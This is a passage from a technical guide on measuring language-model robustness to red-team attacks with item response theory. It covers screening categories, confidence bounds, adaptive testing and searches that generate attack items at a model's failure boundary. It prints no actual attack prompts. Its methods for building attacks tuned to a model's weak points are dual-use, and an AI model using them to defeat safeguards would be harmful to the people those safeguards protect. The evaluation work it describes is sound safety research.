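weighted rate = sum of (share × category's failure rate)

standard error = √(sum of (share² × rate × (1 − rate) / number of items))

Weighting by the expected requests in the last column gives a failure rate of 3.2%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Weighting by the bank's own composition gives 6.4%. The same responses can therefore give a failure rate of 3.2%, 6.4% or 14%, and a reader needs to know the weights to interpret any of them.

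If the category failure rates were the same, the random draw would estimate the 3.2% slightly more precisely, with a standard error of 1.3 points, because it contains twice as many direct requests. But the standard error for hidden instructions would rise from 6.5 points to 11.8. The main reason to draw equally from the categories is to learn about each one. For overall scores on tests of general ability, *MINCE* (2026) found that random and stratified draws performed about equally well once the subset was large enough.

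A weighted average also assumes that the mix of requests stays the same. Attackers who discover that hidden instructions work 30% of the time will use more of them, so the category results should appear alongside the average.

### How much a clean category shows

Suppose a model resists every item in a category. If its true failure rate there is p, and the items are independent random draws from the category, the chance of resisting all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

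upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 items the bound is 13.9%. A failure rate of 14% would produce a clean result about one time in twenty, so 20 clean responses can't rule out a lower rate, such as 10%. For larger numbers of items, the bound is approximately 3/n.

The table shows what this requires in a bank with AIR-Bench's categories.

| Items per category, all resisted | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Responses for 45 categories | Responses for 314 categories |
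|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 225 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 26% | 450 | 3,140 |
| 20 | 14% | 900 | 6,280 |
| 59 | 5% | 2,655 | 18,526 |
| 299 | 1% | 13,455 | 93,886 |

A screen that covers many categories can seldom measure each one precisely. Twenty items in each of AIR-Bench's 314 categories would take 6,280 responses, but the benchmark has only 5,694 items, so even running all of it couldn't give a 14% bound in every category.

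One failure in 20 items raises the bound from 14% to 22%, and a tester who sees one failure needs 93 items instead of 59 for a 5% bound. A lower confidence level requires fewer items. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 clean trials are enough for a 5% bound at 90% confidence.

Before they see the results, testers should decide what upper bound on the error rate they will accept. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false admissions among 20 components in a test of an AI evaluation method, with an upper bound of 13.9% on the false admission rate. This passed because the study had set a tolerance of 20% in advance. With a tolerance of 10%, the same result would have been inconclusive.

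The 14% bound is for similar attacks that the bank doesn't contain. If a category contains 20 items and a model resists all of them, its failure rate on those items is zero under that test. In its 2026 report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, likewise distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items.

That wider claim depends on how people collected the items. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 27.0% of the benchmarks it reviewed used convenience samples and 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. A bank built from whatever attacks were easy to find may not represent its categories well, and the formula can't correct for that.

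Related items weaken the result further. A clean result on 18 independent items gives a bound of 15%. If an AIR-Bench category's 18 prompts are six requests in three wordings each, and a model always treats the three wordings alike, the bound rises to 39%.

Using the 45 broader categories shortens the test but can hide narrow weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues found that models refused hate speech prompts more consistently than prompts in any other broad category, but many models had low refusal rates for hate speech about genetic information, or about gender and occupation. Twenty items spread across the hate speech category might include only one or two on those subjects.

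### Choosing a fixed test of informative items

Testers can choose the items that best distinguish models, instead of drawing at random, and give the same set to every model. Spagliardi and colleagues developed three ways to do this with item response theory. Each starts with a calibrated bank and the estimated robustness of a group of training models. The researchers first dropped the items on which nearly all the models agreed.

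The tester can choose items by their **total Fisher information**. This means calculating each item's Fisher information for every training model, adding up the results, and taking the items with the highest totals. This method maximises the total information about the group, regardless of how that information is divided among the models. If most of the training models are robust, the test may contain almost no items that measure the weak ones.

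**Marginal Fisher information.** The tester builds the test one item at a time. At each step, the tester tries every remaining item and keeps the one that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors:

sum over models of 1 / √(information from the items chosen so far)

Extra information about a model reduces its standard error by less and less, so this rule favours models that the test still measures poorly. The procedure is greedy, so it makes the best choice at each step without checking whether another combination would be better overall.

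Under **marginal Fisher information with difficulty quartiles**, the tester divides the bank into four equal groups by difficulty and takes an item from each group in turn, using the marginal rule within the group. This method also aims for small standard errors, but it gives up some precision on the training models to guarantee a spread of difficulties. That spread may help if later models are stronger or weaker than the training group. If most attacks in the bank are easy, however, at least two of the four quartiles will still be easy.

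Items A and C from the earlier worked example show how the first two rules differ. Item A is easy, while item C is harder and discriminates twice as sharply. Suppose the bank contains several items of each kind, and the training group has three models at θ = 1 and one at θ = −2. The table shows the first two choices under each rule.

| Rule | Items chosen | Standard error for each model at θ = 1 | Standard error for the model at θ = −2 | Sum for all four models |
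|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total information | C, C | 0.71 | 7.12 | 9.24 |
| Marginal information | C, A | 0.98 | 1.96 | 4.90 |

Both rules start with an item like C. The total rule then picks another item like C, because it gives a lot of information about three of the four models. The marginal rule instead picks an item like A. Compared with a second item like C, this makes the estimates for the three robust models slightly worse and the estimate for the weak model far better.

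### Why informative items make a poor screen

None of the three rules depends on an item's category. If every training model resists all the attacks in a category, those attacks give no information about how the models differ, so the rules leave them out. A new model whose developer has damaged its safety training might fail to resist them, but the fixed test would not include them.

A test of informative items also omits attacks that defeat every model, although these may be the most urgent to fix. Zeng and colleagues found that models had low refusal rates when asked for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law. If all models gave such advice, the test would omit the subject.

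Spagliardi and colleagues roughly reproduced AIR-Bench's ranking of models with a fixed test of about a dozen items. A test that short can cover at most about a dozen of the 314 categories, so it can show which of two models is generally more robust but not which categories either model is weak in.

Choosing items by information also distorts the failure rate. Suppose a bank has 900 items like A and 100 like C. A model at θ = 1 fails about 5% of the items like A and half of those like C, so it fails 9.3% of the whole bank. It would fail about 50% of a test that contained only items like C.

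One way to recover the overall failure rate is to estimate θ from the short test, use the 2PL formula to predict the chance of failure on every item in the bank, and average the results. In this example, that gives 9.3% if the estimate of θ is correct. But this method assumes that the model is equally robust in every category, which a screen is supposed to check.

Another method is to draw items with known but unequal probabilities and weight each failure by the inverse of its item's probability. From the same bank, a tester might draw 50 items of each kind, so that each item like A represents 18 items and each item like C represents two. If the model fails 2 of the first and 25 of the second, the estimate is (2 × 18 + 25 × 2) / 1,000, or 8.6%. The estimate makes no assumption about θ, but one more failure on an item like A would raise it by 1.8 percentage points. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*,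 a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that uneven weights increase the variance in this way. The method also can't account for items that had no chance of selection, so it can't correct a test made by taking only the most informative items.

A third option is to learn the relationship between the short test and the full score from earlier models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a flexible curve that predicts the full score from the short test's score and the estimated robustness. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, gave each item its own weight:

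predicted full score = w₀ + sum of (w × item's score)

They chose the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights:

sum over models of (full score − predicted score)² + λ × sum of w²

The penalty, whose strength is λ, stops the weights from fitting the quirks of a few models. They found that a version that also uses combinations of items predicted better than the rules in earlier methods, except when very little data was available. But they tested it mainly on general abilities. A regression also can only reproduce patterns found in earlier models. If models that resist role-play have always resisted hidden instructions too, the regression will predict a good overall score for a new model that resists only role-play.

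Category quotas prevent any category from being left out. The tester sets the number of items for each category, then picks the most informative items within it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that pooling different kinds of test can reduce rank agreement. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 0.73 to 0.60 when they spread the items of their short truthfulness test across all eight benchmarks.

Quotas guarantee coverage, but the measured failure rate within each category is still distorted if the tester picks the most informative items. A practical compromise is to draw one set of items at random within each category to estimate failure rates, and add a smaller set of informative items to help place the model on the scale.

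### Reading the results

A screen is much better at finding serious weaknesses than at proving that a category is safe. With five items in each of the 314 categories, or 1,570 responses in total, it would have an 83% chance of producing at least one failure in a category where the true failure rate is 30%, but only a 41% chance where the rate is 10%. The results are useful if the tester investigates the failures and doesn't assume the other categories are safe.

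Some of the apparent failures will be judging errors. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, about 30 of the 314 categories would show at least one failure even if the model never failed. The easiest next step is therefore to read the flagged replies.

Calibration helps the tester decide which of the remaining leads to follow. Suppose a model fails four of 20 items in each of two categories. Given its overall robustness and the items' parameters, the formula predicts four failures in the first category and one in the second. The model does as expected in the first, where the items are harder. Its result in the second suggests a specific weakness, since chance would produce four or more failures there less than 2% of the time. Both failure rates may still be too high for a developer to accept.

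A clean result, like any single-attempt score, is weak evidence about how the model would hold up against an attacker who keeps trying. Results for individual prompts are also unreliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a single response disagreed with the majority of 20 responses on about 7.5% of prompts. For estimating a category's single-attempt failure rate, however, adding new prompts is usually better than repeating old ones, because new prompts also reduce the error from the choice of items.

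The results also apply only to the types of attack in the specification. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that AIR-Bench uses only single-turn prompts and doesn't explain how its scores relate to risk in deployment. A model could refuse all 5,694 prompts and still comply with a harmful request during a longer conversation.

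## How is a targeted test of a suspected weakness drawn?

A targeted test measures a model's robustness more precisely in one category where the model looked weak. Testers choose items from that category with difficulty at or somewhat above the model's estimated robustness there, and give the model enough of them to reach a standard error they set in advance.

A targeted test should use items that are new to the model, because some of the weaknesses found by a broad screen are due to chance. If a model's true failure rate is 10% in each of 45 categories, and the screen has 20 items per category, there is an 86% chance that at least one category will show five or more failures. Counting those failures again in the targeted test would carry the same chance error into the new estimate.

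### Choosing the items

The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends difficult items for a targeted test, which has to mean items that are difficult for the model being tested in the suspected category. If a model's overall robustness is 1 but its robustness to role-play attacks is only −1, it will fail about 95% of role-play items with a difficulty of 2, and the tester will learn very little from each response. The table shows how many items a tester needs for a standard error of 0.3, assuming that every item has a discrimination of 1.

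| Item difficulty compared with the model's robustness in the category | Attacks that succeed | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 45 |
| 1 logit above | 73% | 57 |
| 2 logits above | 88% | 106 |
| 3 logits above | 95% | 246 |

Items below the model's level are just as informative as items the same distance above it, but there are two reasons to choose items slightly above its estimated level. A category that looked weak in the screen probably scored low partly by chance, so the model's real robustness there is likely to be higher than the first estimate. If the developer then fixes the weakness, items that were one logit too hard for the model may match its new level, which makes a before-and-after comparison more precise.

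To decide whether the weakness is real, testers can compare the new estimate with the model's overall robustness. If the category estimate is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.3, and the overall estimate is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2, the gap is 0.9 with a standard error of 0.36. That is 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison only works if the category shares a scale with the other items. If the category has a separate scale whose zero is the panel's average, a low estimate means that the model is weaker than other models in that category, rather than weaker there than it is overall.

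A narrow category may not contain enough items. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts in each of its 314 categories. Even if all 18 were independent, matched the model's level exactly in difficulty and had a discrimination of 1, the standard error would be 0.47.

### One model, two success rates

Choosing items by difficulty changes the attack success rate even when the model stays the same. For a model with a robustness of 1 and items with a discrimination of 1, a general test of attacks with a difficulty of −1 would give a success rate of 12%, and a targeted test of attacks with a difficulty of 3 would give 88%.

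Calibrated scoring puts both results on one scale. When all the items have the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the estimate is simply:

θ = b + ln(attacks resisted / attacks that succeeded)

If the model resists 88 of 100 easy attacks, the estimate is −1 + ln(88/12), or 0.99. If it resists 12 of 100 hard ones, the estimate is 3 + ln(12/88), or 1.01. Both estimates have a standard error of about 0.31.

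The two estimates agree only if the judge is accurate, and hard tests are especially sensitive to successful attacks that the judge misses. If the judge misses 10% of successful attacks but makes no other errors, and the recorded difficulties are correct, the easy test will give an estimate of 1.12 and the hard test 1.66. A targeted test therefore needs more human checking of the replies scored as safe than a screen does.

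Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, make the same complaint about attack success rates, since evaluators often adjust the difficulty of their attacks to the model. They tested the remedy on 22 datasets, including AIR-Bench, with 172 language models. For each dataset, they left one model out of the calibration and scored it on 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each. The model's average scores on the subsets were often far from its result on the whole dataset, while the range of its Rasch estimates included that result. They counted a method as reliable if the range of its 100 estimates included the full-dataset value, which is a lenient criterion because most of the estimates could still be poor.

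Another of their comparisons shows that question difficulties help to predict individual answers. They scored models on 50 random questions and used the scores to predict the answers to 50 others. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. The Rasch score reached 0.78. The average score reached 0.50, which is no better than guessing, but it could not have done better because it gives every question the same probability. Its low AUC is therefore not evidence that an average from a random sample is a bad estimate of the overall average.

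### When the bank has too few hard items

A bank may have no items difficult enough for the most robust models, so their scores cluster near the maximum, which testers call a ceiling effect. On Anthropic's red-team dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated robustness ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues interpret this spread as ranking the safest models more finely than raw scores do, and report an even larger separation among 19 high-scoring models on HarmBench.

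Counting failures is one way to test that interpretation. The table shows how precisely the number of failures on 1,000 items determines a model's log-odds of resisting. Those log-odds would equal θ if every item had a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

| Failures in 1,000 items | Log-odds of resisting | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.10 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 4.82 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 5.81 | 0.58 |
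| 1 | 6.91 | 1.00 |

A model with 43 failures is clearly less robust than a model with one. Models with eight and three failures are about one unit apart, but that gap could easily be chance. If two equally robust models had 11 failures between them, all on different items, the split would be at least as uneven as eight to three about 23% of the time. A score above 0.95 means fewer than 50 failures, so 67 models share only 50 possible totals, and most have a total close to another model's. Large gaps in the finer ranking are therefore believable, but small ones are mostly noise.

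The size of the gaps at the top also depends on an assumption. Spagliardi and colleagues estimated robustness with a standard normal prior, which treats a value above 6 as a less than one-in-a-billion event. Their formula for the estimate implies that:

sum of a × (x − P(θ)) = θ

Here x is 1 for each attack the model resisted and 0 for each one that succeeded. At θ = 6.06, the number of attacks the model resisted, with each attack weighted by its discrimination, must exceed the formula's prediction by 6.06. If the discriminations are close to 1 and this is the model with a single failure, the formula predicts about seven failures for it. The prior has lowered the estimate a lot, and a wider prior would have produced a higher one. The same prior keeps the reported standard error from exceeding 1, even when the responses provide little information.

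Adding more easy items would be inefficient. With discriminations of 1, the 1,000 dialogues give about as much information on a model that fails in only one of them as four attacks at the model's own level would. Twenty such attacks would give a standard error of about 0.45.

Hard items are harder to calibrate, however, because few models on the panel resist them. On a panel of 192 models with a standard normal spread of robustness, only about 13 would resist an item of difficulty 3. Even if the models' robustness were known exactly, the standard error of that item's difficulty would be about 0.30, compared with 0.16 for an item of difficulty 0.

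### Generating items to a chosen difficulty

If a bank lacks items at some level, testers can try to write them as needed. In *Raising the Bar*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe GETA, an early method for doing this, which they first released in 2024. They trained a language model on 15,000 existing items about bias, ethics and toxicity so that it could write new items for a given difficulty and discrimination. GETA then tests a model in ten rounds. In each round it generates 100 items, requesting a difficulty equal to the tested model's current estimated robustness, where a response is most informative.

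All eight models in the study answered the new items, and GETA estimated the items' real parameters from those answers. Only the ten items closest to the requested parameters counted towards the score. GETA retrained its generator on items that were far from the request, so that the generator could learn to write items harder than any in its original data.

Checking the difficulty against real responses is useful, but eight models can't determine it very precisely. With four answers from each, the standard error would be about 0.4 under the same simple assumptions as before, so some of the ten chosen items probably only seemed to match. The generator also contributed little. Jiang, Yi and colleagues scored each method's validity by its correlations with public leaderboards and unseen items. Replacing the generator with a fixed pool lowered GETA's score from 0.875 to 0.859. On the unseen items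 that differed most from the training data, the fixed pool did slightly better.

Truong and colleagues trained their generator in two stages. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write a question when given a description of the dataset and a target difficulty. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, with this reward:

reward = −|predicted difficulty − target difficulty|

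A separate model predicts a question's difficulty from its text, without giving the question to a panel. To produce a question, the method generates 64 candidates and keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. The average error was 0.12 on the training data and 0.15 on the test data, almost ten times smaller than with the first stage alone.

Those errors only measure agreement with the predictor, though they seem tiny compared with the uncertainty of most calibrated difficulties. The researchers trained the generator to satisfy the predictor, then used the same predictor to pick the best of 64 attempts. If the predictor is wrong about a kind of question, the generator may learn to produce that kind.

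Truong and colleagues also generated two new sets of 1,000 questions in the style of AIR-Bench and ran them, along with the original questions, on 35 models. Adding the generated questions hardly changed the estimates for the 27 models used in calibration. The new estimates correlated at 0.96 with the original ones, but both used the original questions. For the other eight models, estimates from the generated questions alone correlated at 0.81 with estimates from the originals. This is a fairer test because the two sets of estimates share no questions, but with eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96. Neither correlation shows whether an individual question has the requested difficulty.

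Text alone may not reveal an item's difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested language models on items from a large reading and writing exam. All of them struggled to recognise the hard items, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Items of different difficulty were also mixed together in the numerical representations of their text, the kind of input that Truong and colleagues' predictor uses. However, the exam's difficulty levels describe human students, and difficulty for a language model may be easier to predict.

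In its textbook, Stanford AIMS Lab suggests checking generated items by pairing them with human-written ones on the same content, calibrating both, and accepting the generated items if the difficulties correlate above 0.8. A constant difference in difficulty between the two sets is harmless because testers can subtract it. The lab considers 20 to 50 human-written items enough, but a correlation of 0.8 from 20 pairs has a confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.92, so 50 would be safer. The lab also warns against using a generator from the same family as the model being tested, since the items may avoid weaknesses that the two share.

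### Searching for the point where a model starts to fail

Wang and colleagues avoid predicting difficulty by trying each new item on the target model. Their search looks for items that the model passes about half the time, which they call its boundary. In each round, the search picks a plain request and up to three of the devices that make requests harder to handle, combines them into an item, and runs it repeatedly on the target. The item then earns a reward that depends on its pass rate, p:

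reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

An item earns a reward of 1 if the model passes it half the time, 0.5 if the model passes it 25% or 75% of the time, and 0 if the model always passes or always fails it. The search favours requests and devices that have earned high rewards. When items are much too easy, it tries adding more devices, and when they are much too hard, it tries fewer. It stops after finding 50 suitable items, after 1,000 rounds, or after 200 rounds in a row without finding a suitable item.

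The reward and the Fisher information in the Rasch model both peak at a pass rate of 50%, but the reward falls faster on either side. An item with a pass rate of 25% receives half the maximum reward but provides three-quarters of the maximum information. The search is therefore more selective than it needs to be for estimating robustness.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues ran it on each of their nine panel models in all four categories, then gave the items it found to the whole panel. If the search worked, the items found for a model should have calibrated difficulties close to that model's robustness. In 34 of the 36 cases, the Rasch model predicted an average pass rate between 35% and 63% for the target model. More robust models also received harder items, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between the models' robustness and the average difficulty of their items.

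The target's own responses helped to calibrate its items, so some of that agreement was built in. When Wang and colleagues left those responses out, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.97. When they also dropped the strongest and weakest models, leaving seven, the correlations were 0.68 for refusing harmful requests and 0.75 for constrained instructions. Both are below the roughly 0.79 required for significance at the 5% level with seven models. The search clearly distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but in those two categories there is little evidence that it correctly orders the models in between.

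Two models were misplaced, both on harmful requests. The predicted pass rate was 71% for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 83% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. These models had passed the items about half the time during the search, but the rest of the panel passed them so often that the calibration gave the items low difficulties.

There are two plausible explanations. The search may have found weaknesses that other models don't share, or the items may discriminate more sharply than the Rasch model allows. If an item has a discrimination of 3 and a language model's ability is 0.8 logits above the item's difficulty, the language model will pass about 92% of the time, and fitting the Rasch model will give a gap of 2.4 logits instead of 0.8. The first explanation would mean that the tester had found the kind of weakness a targeted test is meant to find, but also that one difficulty can't describe the item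 for every model.

Wang and colleagues then tried the search on new models outside the panel's range. The most robust panel model had an estimate of 1.05 for refusing harmful requests. For Falcon-H1R-7B, a short adaptive test gave 4.91 and the full bank gave 3.60. The search found 50 new items, of which 47 were usable, and adding them changed the two estimates to 3.12 and 3.28. The short test's original estimate had been too high by well over a logit, which shows how little information a bank provides about a model far above its hardest items.

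The search didn't always bring the short test and the full bank into agreement. For phi-4, they gave robustness estimates of 2.76 and 2.19 before the search and 2.80 and 2.26 after it. The reported standard errors, 0.05 and 0.03, are far too small to explain that gap because they are calculated as if every item's difficulty were known exactly. The new items' difficulties were estimated from the responses of nine panel models, all much weaker than phi-4. Giving 50 new items to the panel also takes 18,000 responses. The search can't skip this step, because a single model's responses aren't enough to separate its robustness from the items' difficulty.

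### The boundary and the worst failure

A search for a model's boundary and an ordinary automated attack both generate prompts and keep the ones that do best, but the ideal prompt for an attack is one that the model always fails. Jiang, Yi and colleagues tried two automatic red-teaming methods as tests of their eight models, and every model scored close to zero. The results showed that all eight could fail, but the scores could not be used to rank them.

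The boundary is the attack difficulty at which the model fails half the time. It is the right measure for comparing two models or checking whether a fix worked. For deciding whether to release the model, the worst failure may matter more, because it shows what a determined attacker could achieve. A model can have a high boundary and still have one disastrous weakness. The boundary also doesn't reflect severity, since two items with the same difficulty and discrimination count equally even if failing one produces an insult and failing the other produces dangerous instructions.

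The results of the two kinds of search need to be reported differently. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed sets of prompts are useful for comparison, but argues that red-teaming should also find new failures. It reports the number of distinct confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time, the number of threat categories they cover, their severity, and how far they differ from known examples. It also reports how often failures recur on repeated trials and how often experts reject them as false alarms. These figures depend heavily on the attacker's skill and the time available. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate can be meant to measure either a system's safety or an attack's effectiveness. The same is true of a discovery rate.

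A bank can't reveal a new kind of attack, however large it is. For harmful requests, Wang and colleagues' search could draw on 875 plain requests and 397 devices. There are about 10 million ways to choose three devices for each request, so the search can produce new items, but only from parts that people had already collected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of attack would require new entries in the collection. Their multi-turn conversations also follow fixed scripts, which keeps each item the same for every model but leaves out attackers who adapt.

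When a free-form search finds a new kind of failure, that one success doesn't show how robust the model is to similar attacks. To find out, testers can write several dozen different items of the same kind, calibrate them, and run a targeted test. A low robustness estimate from a targeted test, in turn, is a good reason to have experienced attackers spend their next few hours on that category.

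## How does an adaptive test choose the next item?

A targeted test requires a rough estimate of the model's robustness before anyone can choose the items. An adaptive test starts with a guess and improves it after every response, in a loop:

1. The tester starts with an estimate of the model's robustness, usually 0, the panel's average.
2. Software calculates the Fisher information of every unused item at that estimate and selects the item with the most.
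3. The model responds, and the judge scores the response.
4. The software estimates the robustness again from all the responses so far.
5. The test ends if it has met the stopping rule. Otherwise, the loop returns to step 2.

The next attack is therefore usually harder if the model resisted the last one and easier if it failed. If all the items discriminate equally, the most informative item is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate.

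Stanford AIMS Lab suggests 30 to 50 items per model and says an adaptive test can match the precision of a fixed one with a third to a half as many items. The saving depends on how far the model's ability is from the middle of the bank's difficulty range. In a Rasch bank whose difficulties follow a standard normal distribution, perfectly matched items would match the precision of a random draw with 17% fewer items for a model at θ = 0 and 54% fewer for a model at θ = 2. Larger savings are possible if items differ in discrimination, because the software can also pick the items that discriminate best.

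### Updating the estimate

*Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (Han, 2018) points out that maximum likelihood, the scoring method described earlier, often fails at the start of an adaptive test. If a model has resisted every attack so far, a higher θ always makes the responses more probable, so there is no finite estimate.

Adaptive tests avoid this by starting with a prior distribution, usually a standard normal. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the responses gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each level of robustness is after those responses. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation takes the peak of the posterior, and expected a posteriori (EAP) estimation takes its average.

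Spagliardi and colleagues find the peak by repeating this step until the estimate settles:

new θ = θ + [sum of a(x − P) − θ] / [1 + sum of a²P(1 − P)]

Here x is 1 if the model resisted the item and 0 if it failed. They limit each step to one logit, so that an extreme set of responses can't throw the calculation off. The standard error is:

standard error = 1 / √(1 + sum of the information)

The 1 in both formulas is the information that the prior supplies. EAP needs no search for a peak. The software calculates the posterior at many values of θ and averages them:

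θ = sum of (θ × prior × likelihood) / sum of (prior × likelihood)

The standard deviation of the posterior then serves as the standard error.

Suppose a tester uses Rasch items with a discrimination of 1, and the bank always has an item at exactly the required difficulty. The first item has a difficulty of 0, and the model resists it. The MAP step is (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.25), which moves the estimate from 0 to 0.40, and repeating the step for the same response barely changes it. The table shows the rest of the run, with EAP estimates from the same responses for comparison.

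| Item difficulty | Result | MAP estimate | Standard error | EAP estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | Resists | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 0.40 | Resists | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 0.74 | Fails | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The fourth item would have a difficulty of 0.45. The two methods hardly differ here, and after three items both estimates are still very uncertain. Each matched item adds at most 0.25 to the information, so reaching a standard error of 0.35 takes at least 29 items in total. The next table gives the minimum for other targets and for sharper items.

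| Target standard error | Matched items needed, a = 1 | Matched items needed, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 29 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 396 | 99 |

The prior also pulls every estimate towards the panel's average. After 29 matched items, the prior still supplies about 12% of the information, so a model whose true robustness is 3 would score about 2.6 on average. This bias matters most for the strongest models, and the standard error doesn't include it. Han notes that test developers often prefer maximum likelihood because of this bias, and that some tests use EAP for the early items and maximum likelihood for the final score.

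### Two trials on general ability

Researchers first applied the method to language models in tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the 2PL model to calibrate six benchmarks on 102 language models. They then tested copies of six other models saved at different points in training, using MAP estimates and a fixed number of items.

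Two kinds of error were measured. Rank error is the distance between a model copy's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same ability. Fluctuation is how much the score varies between successive copies of a model, relative to the score's overall change. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
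|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, 2PL score | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, 2PL score | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Adaptive selection clearly improves the ranking with 10 items. With 500 items, nearly all the improvement comes from the 2PL scoring, though adaptive selection still halves the fluctuation. A single scale suits these conditions well because copies of one model at different stages of training probably differ mostly in overall ability, while models from different developers can differ in more ways.

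*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger panel of more than 3,000 models for each of five benchmarks. Its method, ATLAS, uses the 3PL model and EAP updates, and stops at a target standard error. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, ATLAS administered an average of 41 items from a bank of 5,600 to reach a target of 0.1. The resulting ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for a random draw of 100 items. One unit on this scale is roughly the panel's standard deviation.

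Some of the 0.157 difference arises because Li and colleagues scored the whole bank with a different estimator from the one in the adaptive test. When they used EAP for both, the difference fell to 0.087.

A red-teaming bank might not be able to reach a standard error of 0.1 with only 41 items. The average item would have to supply about 2.4 units of information, which requires a discrimination of at least 3.1. With discriminations around 1, the same precision would take about 400 perfectly matched items.

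### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of items. This makes the amount of testing predictable, but some models get more precise estimates than others. The alternative is to stop when the standard error reaches a target, which gives every model about the same precision but varies the number of items.

Hofmann and colleagues tried the second rule on HellaSwag with copies of one model saved during training. They stopped each test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 items for the earliest copies and more than 80 for some from the middle of training, so no fixed length would have suited them all.

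A test with a target also needs a maximum length. If a model has a robustness of 4 and the hardest items in the bank have a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, reaching 0.35 takes at least 69 items instead of 29. If the bank has fewer than 69 items near that difficulty, the test can't reach the target. Li and colleagues set a maximum of 500 items, and a minimum of 30 so that a few lucky answers couldn't end a test early. With looser targets of 0.2 and 0.3, their HellaSwag tests averaged 30 items, so nearly all of them must have met the target by the time they reached the minimum.

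The estimator also affects when a test stops. Maximum likelihood uses no prior, so it needs 33 matched items to reach a standard error of 0.35, instead of the 29 needed with a prior. *Interactions Between Termination Criteria and Ability Estimators in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes efficiency and precision as depending heavily on both the estimator and the stopping rule.

Stopping a test at a target standard error is risky if the items are poorly calibrated. Fink, König and Frey (2025) explain in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* that the usual standard error is too small because it ignores errors in the item parameters, so the test can stop too soon. Adaptive selection makes this worse by favouring items whose discrimination is overestimated.

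For example, the sharpest AdvBench items kept only 68% of their recorded discrimination after regularisation. If the same is true of the items an adaptive test chooses, a test that stops at a reported standard error of 0.35 has an actual standard error of about 0.48.

Fink and colleagues compared three remedies in simulations, and a fully Bayesian method clearly worked best. The software keeps many plausible values for each parameter from the calibration and averages over them whenever it updates the estimate, so an item with an uncertain discrimination has less influence. They recommend the method particularly where a large calibration panel isn't feasible, as is usual in red-teaming.

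### Why the same items keep coming up

An item with a discrimination of 2 gives more information than a perfectly matched item with a discrimination of 1, as long as its difficulty is within 1.3 logits of the estimate. A test that always picks the most informative item can therefore keep choosing a few highly discriminating items over others of similar difficulty. Han calls this rule greedy and illustrates it with a simulated test of 30 items from a bank of 300, which used the most discriminating items far too often and many others hardly at all.

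Starting every test from the same estimate adds to the repetition. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, the first item was always the same for this reason. If the rule for choosing items is fixed, only two second items are possible, one for each result on the first.

ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items to avoid choosing the same ones repeatedly, but this only partly works. On HellaSwag, two models' tests still shared about 11% of their items on average, whereas two random draws of 41 items from that bank would share about 0.7%. Developers are also more likely to learn of items that are used heavily.

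Another approach is to save the most discriminating items for later. Early in a test, the estimate of the model's robustness is poor, and a highly discriminating item is useful only if its difficulty is close to the model's actual robustness. Suppose the estimate is 0 but the actual robustness is 1.5. An item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 3 then gives less information (0.10) than one with the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1 (0.15). In the method Han calls a-stratification, the tester sorts the bank into groups by discrimination and uses the least discriminating group first. This method requires a fixed test length, because the software has to know when to move to the next group.

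### Keeping the categories in balance

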